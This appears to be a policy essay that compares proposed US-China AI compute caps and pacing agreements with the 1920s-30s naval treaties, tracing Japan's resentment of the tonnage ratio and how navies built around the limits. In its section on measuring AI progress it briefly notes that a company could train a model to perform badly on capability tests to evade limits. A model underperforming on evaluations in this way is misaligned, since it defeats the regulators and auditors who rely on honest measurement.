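A training-run cap limits the number of operations anyone may use to train one model, and the limit is the same for every party. Suppose the largest American run is already at the cap and the largest Chinese run is a quarter of that size. If China doubles the size of its runs every year, it reaches the cap in two years. American developers cannot exceed the cap in the meantime, so their lead in the size of training runs disappears. A party that started at one sixteenth of the cap would need four years at the same rate.

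The idea has been around for some time. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, was a worldwide ban on systems above a compute threshold.

The Washington treaty set equal limits on the size and guns of each new battleship but unequal limits on how many each navy could have. Japan could match any new American battleship, but it could have only nine battleships to America's fifteen. A cap on training runs without a limit on chips would work in much the same way. China could eventually train a model as large as any new American one, but with a ninth as many chips, it could train fewer models at once and run fewer copies.

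The level of the ceiling also matters. Britain kept the *Hood*, although it was heavier than the treaty allowed new ships to be. Negotiators might likewise set an AI ceiling below the largest existing models and let their owners keep using them. The laggard then could not catch up by training a bigger model and would have to find better methods.

Slowing progress itself would lengthen the United States' lead in time, even if both countries slow equally. If China is six months behind, it needs six months to reach the level the United States has today. If both countries halve their speed, it needs twelve. The gap in capability is the same, but the United States has each new capability to itself for a year instead of half a year. A single pause would not do this. If both countries stop for three months, both schedules move back by three months and China is still six months behind.

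If the United States slows down alone, its lead shrinks. At half speed, a country that is six months ahead loses half a month of its lead every month, and its rival draws level after a year. In that year it makes six months of progress instead of twelve, a delay equal to the lead it gave up. According to Bauschard, Amodei described the same limit in September when he argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

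The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much Chinese progress comes from methods that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, so China would have less to copy if the United States slowed down.

### Whom the main proposals favour

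Dario Amodei's plan would keep the United States ahead. In September, he set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Only the last step involves China. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

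In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that American law should prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. The essay's "speed limit" would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

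The delay would be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the median estimates, which have very wide ranges, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland also estimated that holding up one large training run for six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If these estimates are right, a limit on research slows progress far more than a short hold on a single run.

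Amodei would seek an understanding with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he backs three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as part of his answer to Chinese competition. On these terms, China would agree to slow down while the United States continued to restrict China's supply of chips. Of the main proposals, this one most resembles the naval bargain as Japanese critics of the ratio saw it, but it does not yet include an equivalent of the freeze on Pacific bases.

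The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, accepts the opposite result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could carry out smaller ones freely. One chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 32 years to reach the upper threshold, and a thousand would take about 12 days.

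The chip rules would help enforce the ceiling. Governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities, track new production and check how operators used the chips. They would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the agreement.

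Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Its limit on training is low enough to bind both countries immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. China could therefore train at the permitted maximum from the first day. But the agreement would let people go on using current AI. American companies could keep running models that China would not be allowed to match with a larger training run, just as Britain kept the *Hood*. The ban on research would also make it harder for China to catch up through better methods. The American lead might therefore last longer than Scher and colleagues imply.

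The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a scenario called Plan A that fixes the speed of AI progress but deliberately ends the leader's advantage. In it, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, lists comparable capability in several countries as one of its four principles.

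Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that chip manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers, and that all chips, old and new, would go to secure data centres that both countries audit. Governments would auction permits for scarce computing and robotic capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*.

A slowdown leaves a growing stock of chips that developers are not using for research. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of them to research at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can disable or destroy the other's chips if the deal fails.

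How this would change the ratio depends on which chips are at risk. The summary of the four principles mentions only compute built after the deal. If the American and Chinese stocks had grown from nine and one to, say, 30 and 20, a collapse would return them to nine and one. China would keep what it had learned from the published research but lose its gains in chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a more drastic arrangement, in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and American chips need encrypted messages from China to keep working. That would put most of the American advantage at risk as well.

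Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, would share the frontier only as part of a deal. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Parrack's cap on research compute would not require China's agreement. He starts from American national security and looks for a way to slow down without falling behind. American companies would give up some of their lead while they improved safety and protected their secrets. They could then match Chinese research using a fraction of their own compute, or use more and pull further ahead. If governments wrote an equal cap on research compute into a treaty, China would do better than under Parrack's proposal, but the United States could still run far more AI than China.

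The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait until automated AI research passed a threshold of risk. The government would then encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving existing models and developing applications. This too would suit the country with more chips for serving models.

Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. If they are right, a frozen stock of chips would be the hardest of the four limits for China to accept, and an equal cap on training runs would probably be the easiest. American negotiators who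 wanted to keep their lead would rank these two limits in the opposite order.

### Whether compute can do the work of tonnage

Some critics think that none of these quantities would work. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank that favours limited government, says "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It argues that the number of parameters, or weights, in a model does not correspond to its capability, and that outsiders cannot tell a research programme that complies with a treaty from one that breaks it.

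R Street is right about parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and training it on ten trillion takes 6 × 10^24. The version trained on more text will usually be better, even though the number of parameters is the same, so counting parameters is a little like counting hulls. The number of operations is closer to a ship's tonnage because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of training.

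Supporters of compute governance, or regulating AI through the hardware it needs, make a broader case. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that governments and companies had already begun to use compute to govern AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons why compute is suitable. It takes physical resources, so others can monitor it more easily than data or algorithms. Governments can withhold it, unlike software, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Only a few companies have enough compute to need monitoring.

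Tonnage had similar advantages. A ton counted the same in every navy, and negotiators could add tons up and trade them in small amounts. When Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, Hughes could raise all three ceilings by 5 per cent and preserve the ratio, an adjustment too fine to make in whole battleships.

Chips can also be added up once the parties agree on how much each type counts, for which they would need their own version of standard displacement. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones, so a treaty that did not specify the precision could misstate a chip's capacity by a factor of two. Counting operations alone would also overrate chips with little memory or slow connections. These are awkward technical questions, but so was how to count the fuel in an American battleship, and the negotiators of 1922 found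 a definition that everyone could use.

A more serious difference between chips and battleships is that chips have many other uses. Battleships were useful only for war, so the Washington treaty could limit them and leave merchant shipping alone, apart from a rule against preparing merchant ships in peacetime for guns above 6 inches. An AI chip can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. A ceiling on all chips would restrict hospitals and software companies along with the frontier laboratories. A limit on research or training would spare these users, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

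R Street's objection about research programmes is strongest against an allowance for safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects will mix the two. It would therefore make companies publish the work they count as safety research, so that a company that used the allowance to improve its models would share the benefit with competitors who hadn't paid for the work. The objection has less force against a cap on large training runs. As Scher and colleagues note, frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a small experiment.

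The speed of AI progress has no natural unit. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking it with a combined score of what models can do, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a score would be closer than compute to what governments care about. But a company could train a model to do badly on the tests, whereas a navy could not make a battleship weigh less for an inspection. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors would probably catch a company that did this.

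Compute also measures only what goes into a model, and the same amount produces a more capable model as methods improve. It is still the best substitute for tonnage among the four, and it works best as a limit on the stock of chips, which inspectors can count without asking what the chips are used for. But a freeze on that stock would also hold China at a ninth of American strength more firmly than any other limit.

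## How resentment of the ratio grew in Japan

The 60 per cent ratio was simple enough for any Japanese newspaper reader to remember, and a group of naval officers campaigned against it for more than a decade. They lost in 1922 and again in 1930, but succeeded by the end of 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

### The two Katos

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation at Washington, thought that Japan's security depended on its industry and on avoiding war with the United States. But his chief naval adviser, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, thought American wealth meant that Japan needed a larger peacetime fleet for its size than the United States did. As Sadao Asada explains in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), he reasoned that a rich country could build its warships after a war began, while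 a poor one had to fight with the ships it already had. Kato Kanji also believed that every sovereign state had a right to parity, so he saw 70 per cent as a concession.

Kato Kanji cabled his objections to Tokyo without the knowledge of the minister, Kato Tomosaburo. The cable achieved nothing, because the minister had already won the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Togo Heihachiro, the hero of the war with Russia. According to one account, on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji shouted in tears that "war with America starts now". Some historians doubt the story and think the two men cooperated more closely than it suggests.

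The minister had overruled his officers without persuading them. He hoped to make the decision last by appointing civilian navy ministers and by putting the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans, firmly under the Navy Ministry, which ran the budget and appointments. He became prime minister in June 1922 but died in August 1923 with neither reform complete. While he was ill, the army and navy staffs agreed on a new defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and predicted a clash sooner or later.

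Historians call the treaty's naval supporters the Treaty Faction and its opponents the Fleet Faction. By 1930 the leading supporters in the Navy Ministry had spent much of their careers in administration, while Kato Kanji and his ally Suetsugu Nobumasa had served mainly at sea and on the General Staff. Officers in the fleet also felt the effects of limitation more directly. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. As commander of the Combined Fleet, Kato Kanji tried to make up for the shortage of ships with dangerous night exercises. In August 1927 four cruisers collided in the dark, with 120 casualties, and he told his commanders that they needed more such training because of the ratio.

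The bargain also eased the burden on Japan's budget, with armaments falling from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930, according to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025). In September 1928 a navy committee under Vice Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo still judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it limited the navies of two countries that could easily outbuild Japan.

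But the same committee called 70 per cent in smaller warships absolutely necessary. The factions disagreed about the 1922 treaty and about how dangerous the Americans were, but on paper they agreed to demand 70 per cent next. A year earlier, at Geneva, Japan's delegates had been ready to accept 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, but Osumi Mineo, the vice minister in Tokyo and an ally of Kato Kanji, ordered them to withdraw the offer. By the time of the London conference, any government that accepted less than 70 per cent in an important class of ship would be going against a demand to which the whole navy had committed itself.

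### Who could bind the navy?

The cabinet did so on 1 April 1930, when it accepted the London compromise over the naval staff's objections. This raised a constitutional question. Japan's constitution gave the Emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff advised him on operations without going through the cabinet. A separate article let him fix the peacetime size of the forces but did not specify whose advice he should take. Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi of the Navy Ministry thought the decision belonged to the government, because ships cost money. The General Staff thought it needed a say, because the number of ships determined whether its war plans could work.

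In February Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, asked a colleague in London to send home more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression", which he expected to stir up public opinion and harden the government's position. In March he told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that he was absolutely opposed to the compromise.

Hamaguchi had two advantages: he was running the navy ministry himself while the minister was in London, and on 27 March the Emperor urged him to conclude the treaty quickly. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Kato then tried to appeal to the Emperor to stop the treaty. When that failed, the treaty's opponents accused the cabinet of usurping the Emperor's right of supreme command. The Seiyukai, the main opposition party, found the charge useful and took it up in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Its leaders, though elected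 themselves, argued that an admiral should have a veto over an elected government.

At first the public sided with the cabinet. TIME reported that 15,000 people cheered the chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, when he landed at Kobe, and that the Emperor sent him a 20-gallon cask of sake. A Tokyo report in the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) called the cabinet's independence the most important step yet in breaking the political domination of the army and navy.

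Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930, but the navy demanded money in return. It asked for 500 million yen to make up for the ships it had lost under the treaty, and at first refused to accept less than 378 million. Before ratification, on 23 July, the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers who advised the Emperor, informed him that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty after 1936. The Emperor had tried to make sure that this would not bind Japan at the next conference. Asada regards the treaty as already sabotaged by then.

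A young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station on 14 November 1930, and Hamaguchi died of the wound the following August. *Hamaguchi's Fight*, a 1931 newspaper article, attributed the attack to his attempt to give the cabinet the final say in advising the Emperor on the armed services. He had won the dispute of 1930, but the shooting showed later prime ministers that they might be attacked if they won a similar one.

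### Murder and retirement

In February and March 1932 members of a secret society killed Inoue Junnosuke, Hamaguchi's finance minister, and Dan Takuma, the head of the Mitsui business group. On 15 May young naval officers and army cadets killed the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, even though he had led the Seiyukai during its attack on the London treaty. Three of the officers came from the Naval Academy classes that the 1922 cuts had hit hardest. The courts gave the killers light sentences, and Oh notes that much of the public treated them as heroes.

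Admirals who opposed the treaties exploited the murders. Takahashi Sankichi, vice chief of the Naval General Staff and a confidant of Kato Kanji, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers, and authority shifted from the ministry to the General Staff. Osumi, the vice minister who had rejected the Geneva compromise, became navy minister in 1933. Over the next two years he forced the leading supporters of the treaties into early retirement, including Hori; Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the former vice minister; and Sakonji Seizo, the chief naval adviser at London.

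In September 1933 Osumi told an American news agency that Japan would demand different ratios at the next conference. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and that from mid-1933 it tried to regain control by speaking for itself instead of leaving the argument to well-connected journalists, as it had before. Public anger at the ratio was real, but by 1934 encouraging it was also official policy.

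Two retired admirals with moderate records led the government during these years. Saito Makoto, who had been willing to compromise at Geneva, was prime minister until July 1934. His successor, Okada Keisuke, had helped get the London treaty approved in 1930 and was in office when Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Kato Tomosaburo had been able to overrule the navy while he was a serving minister. Saito and Okada held a higher office, but the officers who would have carried out such a decision had gone.

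### The legal ratio and the actual one

For most of this period Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the treaty ratio provided for, because Japan built much closer to its limits than the United States did. Costlow reports that American building did not keep pace with Japanese building between 1921 and 1938, and that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish.

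In 1930 Kato Kanji used this gap to argue that the London terms would give Japan a lower ratio than it already had. He pointed out that Japan's smaller warships already amounted to 74 per cent of American strength, and its heavy cruisers to more than 80 per cent. The table compares the legal and actual ratios of Japanese to American strength. The first two rows use Kato's figures, and the others count ships in service at their declared tonnage, excluding each navy's small experimental carrier.

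| Class and date | Legal ratio | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All smaller warships, early 1930 | 70% under the London terms | 74% |
| Heavy cruisers, early 1930 | 60%, or 72% until the end of 1935 | Over 80% |
| Capital ships, end of 1932 | 9 ships to 15 | 9 ships to 15 |
| Aircraft carriers, end of 1932 | 81,000 tons to 135,000 (60%) | 53,800 tons to 66,000 (82%) |
| Heavy cruisers, end of 1932 | 12 ships to 15 | 12 ships to 9 |
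| Heavy cruisers, end of 1934 | 12 ships to 15 | 12 ships to 15 |

There was no such gap in capital ships, because neither navy could build new ones. In the other classes, the gap depended on the United States spending little on new ships. Japan had finished all twelve of its heavy cruisers by the middle of 1932, when the United States had finished only eight. Two and a half years later the United States had fifteen, the most the treaty then allowed.

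American policy changed in 1933. That June, President Roosevelt assigned $238 million of public works money to new warships. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 27 March 1934 set the authorised strength of the US Navy at the full treaty limits. It approved a new aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines, all to replace older ships. The destroyers alone came to 94 per cent of Japan's destroyer quota. Congress still had to vote the money each year, but Japanese planners could now expect Japan's actual strength relative to the US Navy to fall towards the treaty ratio.

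Because the United States built less than the treaties allowed during the 1920s, the ratio hurt Japan less than its critics claimed, which made the treaties easier to accept. But the shortfall also meant that when the United States began to build what it was entitled to, Japan experienced this as a loss, although the treaty terms had not changed.

China would probably not get a similar grace period. American AI companies buy advanced chips about as fast as they can get them, so if an agreement set a ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips, the actual ratio would match it from the first day.

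### Four explanations, tested against the dates

Historians and political scientists disagree about why Japan left the naval treaties, variously emphasising its low status, the breakdown of the political settlement in the Pacific, American rearmament and factions in the Japanese navy. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations. The navy declared its opposition to renewal in July 1930, the army seized Manchuria in September 1931, and the government gave notice that it would leave in December 1934.

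The political scientist Steven Ward emphasises status, arguing that when a rising country concludes that the established powers will never accept it as an equal, moderates find it harder to defend the existing order and hardliners gain influence. Japan had grounds for that conclusion, since the other powers kept a racial equality clause out of the League of Nations covenant in 1919 and the United States banned Japanese immigration in 1924. Rohan Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* treats the 1924 law as the turning point because it convinced many moderates that the West would never see Japan as its equal, which strengthened the treaty's opponents.

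Oh objects that the timing is wrong. The two clearest insults came in 1919 and 1924, yet Japan signed a naval limit after each. Even in 1924 the foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, played down the immigration crisis, and in 1927 Japan's delegates offered concessions at Geneva. An explanation that allows ten years between an insult and its effect could fit almost any date.

Status explains the form of Japan's final demand better than its timing. In October 1934 Matsudaira Tsuneo, the ambassador in London, insisted on a common upper limit for all three navies. He rejected even a promise by Japan to build below that limit, because the Japanese public would regard it as a disguised ratio. An admiral who cared only about fighting strength might have settled for a ratio of 75 or 80 per cent. The following month Matsudaira told an American diplomat that the real cause of Japanese hostility to the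 ratio was the immigration law. Roosevelt thought this a "smoke screen", with some reason, since Matsudaira himself had negotiated the compromise of 1930, six years after the law passed.

Oh argues that the Depression destroyed the agreement among Japan's leaders. They had defended the treaties, the gold standard and balanced budgets as a single policy, and when the economy collapsed in 1930 and 1931, the public blamed the whole policy. This accounts well for the change from the cheering crowds of 1930 to the popular assassins of 1932. But the economy had largely recovered by 1934, and poverty had been one of Japan's best reasons to sign in 1922. The Depression discredited the politicians who had defended the treaties, but not their argument that Japan could not afford a naval arms race.

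Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* puts more weight on the political settlement that accompanied the naval limits. In 1922 the powers had promised to respect China's territory. Japan broke that promise by seizing Manchuria, and announced in March 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. After that, the United States was a more likely enemy, and Japan's leaders had less to gain from a reputation for cooperation. This helps explain why a government that had overruled the navy in 1930 followed it in 1934, but it cannot explain why the navy had turned against renewal fourteen months before the seizure. A more hostile United States might also have made the treaty more valuable to Japan, since it limited a country with far greater industrial resources. Nomura's committee had made that case in 1928.

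American rearmament is most plausible as an influence in the final year. The Vinson-Trammell Act came nine months before Japan gave notice. By then, six months had passed since Osumi announced that Japan would demand new ratios, and nearly four years since the navy declared its opposition to renewal. The act may have made the decision more urgent, but it came too late to cause it.

*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) argues almost the reverse, that American weakness encouraged Japan to leave. Japanese naval leaders stopped believing that the United States would use its industrial strength, because the Depression had turned Americans inward. Roosevelt at first seemed to prove them right by continuing to restrain American building even after the Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936. In the earlier model, this means Japan's expected payoff from a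 race, *p*, had risen. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a Japanese planner could have worried that the Americans would build up to their treaty limits and still doubted that they would go beyond them.

The last explanation is the split between factions in the navy. Asada traces the break to the quarrel of 1921, as Saito did when he was prime minister, and Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* also gives the admirals a leading part. This explanation has the best evidence for who wanted to leave and when they decided, but it is weaker on why they succeeded. Kato Kanji's side had existed since 1921 and had lost twice, so something outside the navy must have helped it win the third time. The factions were also less distinct than their names suggest. Yamamoto Isoroku, whom historians often place in the Treaty Faction, opposed the London compromise so fiercely that he threatened to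 hit a finance ministry official who was talking about the budget.

In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May counts Robert Kaufman among the political scientists who concluded from the treaties that governments in general should not sign limits without lasting public support. Japan in 1930 does not fit that warning well, because the treaty was popular when Japan signed it. But the treaty also needed officials willing to defend it, and within four years some of them were dead and others had retired.

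The factional account explains the decision itself better than the other three, but only when combined with the events that removed the Fleet Faction's opponents. The navy had decided by July 1930. The Depression, the Manchurian crisis and the murders then weakened everyone who could have overruled the navy, and American naval shipbuilding gave it a reason not to wait.

### France, Italy and Germany

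Resentment alone did not make countries leave. Joel Blatt shows in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer that France was at least as angry as Japan in 1921. At the opening session the organisers seated the French delegation among the British Dominions. Hughes then left France out of the first round of negotiations, and a month later offered it 175,000 tons of capital ships, the same as Italy. The delegation, which had asked for 350,000 tons, reacted with "stupefaction". French naval planning since 1919 had been based on being stronger than Italy in the Mediterranean.

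In a letter of 16 December, Hughes warned the French premier, Aristide Briand, that France would be responsible if the conference failed, and hinted at France's debts to the United States. Briand gave way two days later, but only on capital ships. He insisted that the ratios should not extend to smaller vessels, for which France wanted 330,000 tons, plus 90,000 tons of submarines.

This was a smaller sacrifice for France than it seemed. A year before the Washington conference, the French naval staff saw no urgent need for battleships and put cruisers first. The navy minister of 1921 thought it madness to follow Britain, the United States and Japan into large construction programmes. The Washington treaty allowed France to begin replacement battleships in 1927, but France did not start one until December 1932. France did not accept the London limits on smaller ships, and in 1936 it signed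 the next naval treaty, which had no ratios.

Italy was pleased to receive the same 33 per cent. Its delegates had told Briand that equality with France was a political necessity for them, and they accepted Hughes's figures at once. France found the same ratio insulting because the two countries compared themselves with different rivals. Italy remained in the Washington system until it lapsed, but refused to sign the 1936 treaty while the League of Nations was imposing sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia.

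Germany accepted a formal ratio later than the others and kept to it for the shortest time. The peace treaty of 1919 had left it a fleet of 108,000 tons, with another 36,000 in reserve. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, or about 420,000 tons, which allowed it to nearly triple its navy. Hitler repudiated the agreement on 28 April 1939, three months after he had approved a plan for a much bigger fleet. The German surface navy had still not reached 35 per cent when war began in September, so the limit had never stopped Germany from building a ship its yards were ready to build.

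France and Italy accepted about half of Japan's share and stayed, so the size of the ratio does not explain who stayed and who left. The limits on France and Italy applied mainly to ships they could not afford or did not much want, and both could build as many cruisers and submarines as they liked. Japan's limits applied to battleships from the start, and after 1930 also to the cruisers and submarines its navy hoped would make up for the limits on battleships. Germany left once it planned to build more than its limit allowed. It also mattered who could overrule the admirals. The chief French naval expert complained that Briand had bypassed the delegation to settle the matter, but nobody in Paris claimed that a premier lacked the authority.

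Four countries in one decade cannot prove a rule, and Hitler's Germany would probably have broken any limit. But the pattern suggests that the important question for an AI agreement is how soon the limit would stop China from doing something it wants to do. A freeze on chips would constrain China immediately, as the battleship ratio constrained Japan. A cap on training runs set well above China's largest run today would leave it room to grow for some years, as the 35 per cent limit did for Germany.

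## How navies built around the limits

Japan's admirals resented the treaties, but while bound by them they looked for strength that the limits did not measure, as did other navies, including the American one. This is called qualitative evasion, and much of it is lawful. Navies moved their spending to classes of ship without a limit, built ships up to the largest permitted size and got more fighting power out of each ton. They also designed auxiliary ships for quick conversion into warships, and some declared false weights. Only the false weights were plainly dishonest, but they shifted the balance far less than the lawful building of cruisers.

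### The cruiser race

At Washington, Hughes wanted the 5:5:3 ratio to cover cruisers and destroyers as well as battleships, but Britain and France refused. Britain proposed 450,000 tons of cruisers for itself, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan, which the others also rejected. The negotiators dropped the totals and only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain suggested these figures partly to keep its new Hawkins-class cruisers, which weighed just under 10,000 tons.

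Each navy could therefore build as many large cruisers as it could afford, and Japan took advantage of this. Jon Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, calculates that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, while the United States had 155,000. The battleship ratio would have limited Japan to 60 per cent of the American figure, or 93,000 tons, which is 121,000 tons less than it had.

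Between the Washington treaty and late 1932, the five powers began only two battleships, both British and specifically allowed by the treaty. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon goes too far when he calls this ten-year pause "a fiction" on the grounds that the treaty rechannelled competition into heavy cruisers and submarines. Cruisers were also much cheaper than battleships, so Japan could build many of them while spending a shrinking share of its budget on armaments.

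The pause also led navies to spend more on aircraft carriers, which the admirals had not planned. Hoffman notes that the American General Board regularly asked Congress for new carriers but ranked them last and the modernisation of old battleships first. The British and Japanese navies had similar priorities. Carriers proved more useful than battleships in the Second World War, so in this case the treaty steered all three navies towards the better weapon.

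Japan also found a gap in the carrier rules. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a lighter one would not count towards Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit. In 1929 Japan laid down the *Ryujo*, designed at about 8,000 tons to use this gap. Before the launch in 1931, the navy doubled the ship's required aircraft to 48, which meant putting a second hangar on top of the first. Old Tokyo's *I.J.N. light aircraft carrier Ryujo, c. 1935* describes the result as top-heavy and only marginally stable. The *Ryujo* was back in the shipyard within a year of completion, and later alterations took it past 10,000 tons.

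### What the London treaty closed and opened

Before the *Ryujo* was afloat, the London treaty of 1930 closed the gap in the carrier rules by counting any warship built to carry aircraft as a carrier, whatever its weight. Two further articles, printed by NavWeaps, banned guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less and banned designing any carrier to take heavier guns than the treaties allowed. Without these rules, a navy could have built a heavy cruiser and called it a carrier.

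The London treaty's limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships ended the cruiser race between Japan, Britain and the United States. The treaty also kept destroyers from growing into small cruisers by limiting each one to 1,850 tons and 5-inch guns, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

But the new definitions created new gaps. The treaty classed cruisers as heavy or light by whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches. Naval Gazing (2019) points out that a light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, so a navy that had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers could build ships just as large with more but smaller guns. Japan did this with the Mogami class, whose ships had fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The United States then built the Brooklyn class, with fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons.

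The treaty also did not limit surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan had wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers for coastal work, but they would have used too much of its destroyer allowance. According to Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese engineering case study, the navy replaced them with the Chidori class of torpedo boats, which weighed about 530 tons and did not count toward the allowance. It planned twenty, about 10,600 tons in total, which would have added about a tenth to Japan's destroyer allowance of 105,500 tons.

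These gaps were much smaller than the ones the treaty closed. Before 1930 Japan could have built any number of cruisers, but afterwards every Mogami-class cruiser counted against a fixed allowance of 100,450 tons. Torpedo boats under 600 tons were exempt, but they were too small to be powerful warships.

### Building up to the line

Many cruisers of the First World War had weighed less than 5,000 tons. Once the Washington treaty set a maximum of 10,000 tons, navies treated that as the normal size for a new cruiser, because a smaller ship might have to fight one of 10,000 tons. Under the London treaty, the American allowance for heavy cruisers came to exactly 10,000 tons a ship, and Japan's covered eight ships of 10,000 tons and four older ones of 7,100.

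Designers had to estimate a ship's weight years before anyone could check it, and some navies were cautious. The two British battleships of the 1920s, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, weighed about 34,000 tons each, 1,000 below the limit. The first American treaty cruiser, the *Pensacola*, weighed about 9,100 tons, 900 below the limit for cruisers. Its designers could have used that margin for armour, so their caution left the United States with a weaker ship than the treaty allowed.

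France stayed under the battleship limit on purpose. It built the *Dunkerque* at 26,500 tons, when the treaty would have allowed it 35,000.

### More fighting power from each ton

All the navies rebuilt their old battleships. The Washington treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but they could not change its side armour or the number or calibre of its main guns. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes how Japan started with its oldest capital ships, the four battlecruisers of the Kongo class, which the treaty listed at 27,500 tons each. Work on the *Haruna* began in 1924. The rebuilding of the *Hiei* was interrupted by the London treaty, which required Japan to take the ship out of its battle line.

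This allowance did little to change the ratio. If Japan had added the full 3,000 tons to all nine of its remaining capital ships, it would have gained 27,000 tons. The United States could have added 45,000 tons to its fifteen, so Japan's gain would again have been 60 per cent of the American one. The Americans also raised the elevation of the guns in some of their old battleships to increase their range. Britain protested that this broke the treaty.

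The definition of standard displacement could also be exploited, because it excluded reserve feed water for the boilers. A layer of liquid inside the hull helps absorb the shock of a torpedo. The designers of the *Nelson* and *Rodney* reportedly used reserve feed water for this layer, so that part of the ships' protection did not count toward the treaty limit.

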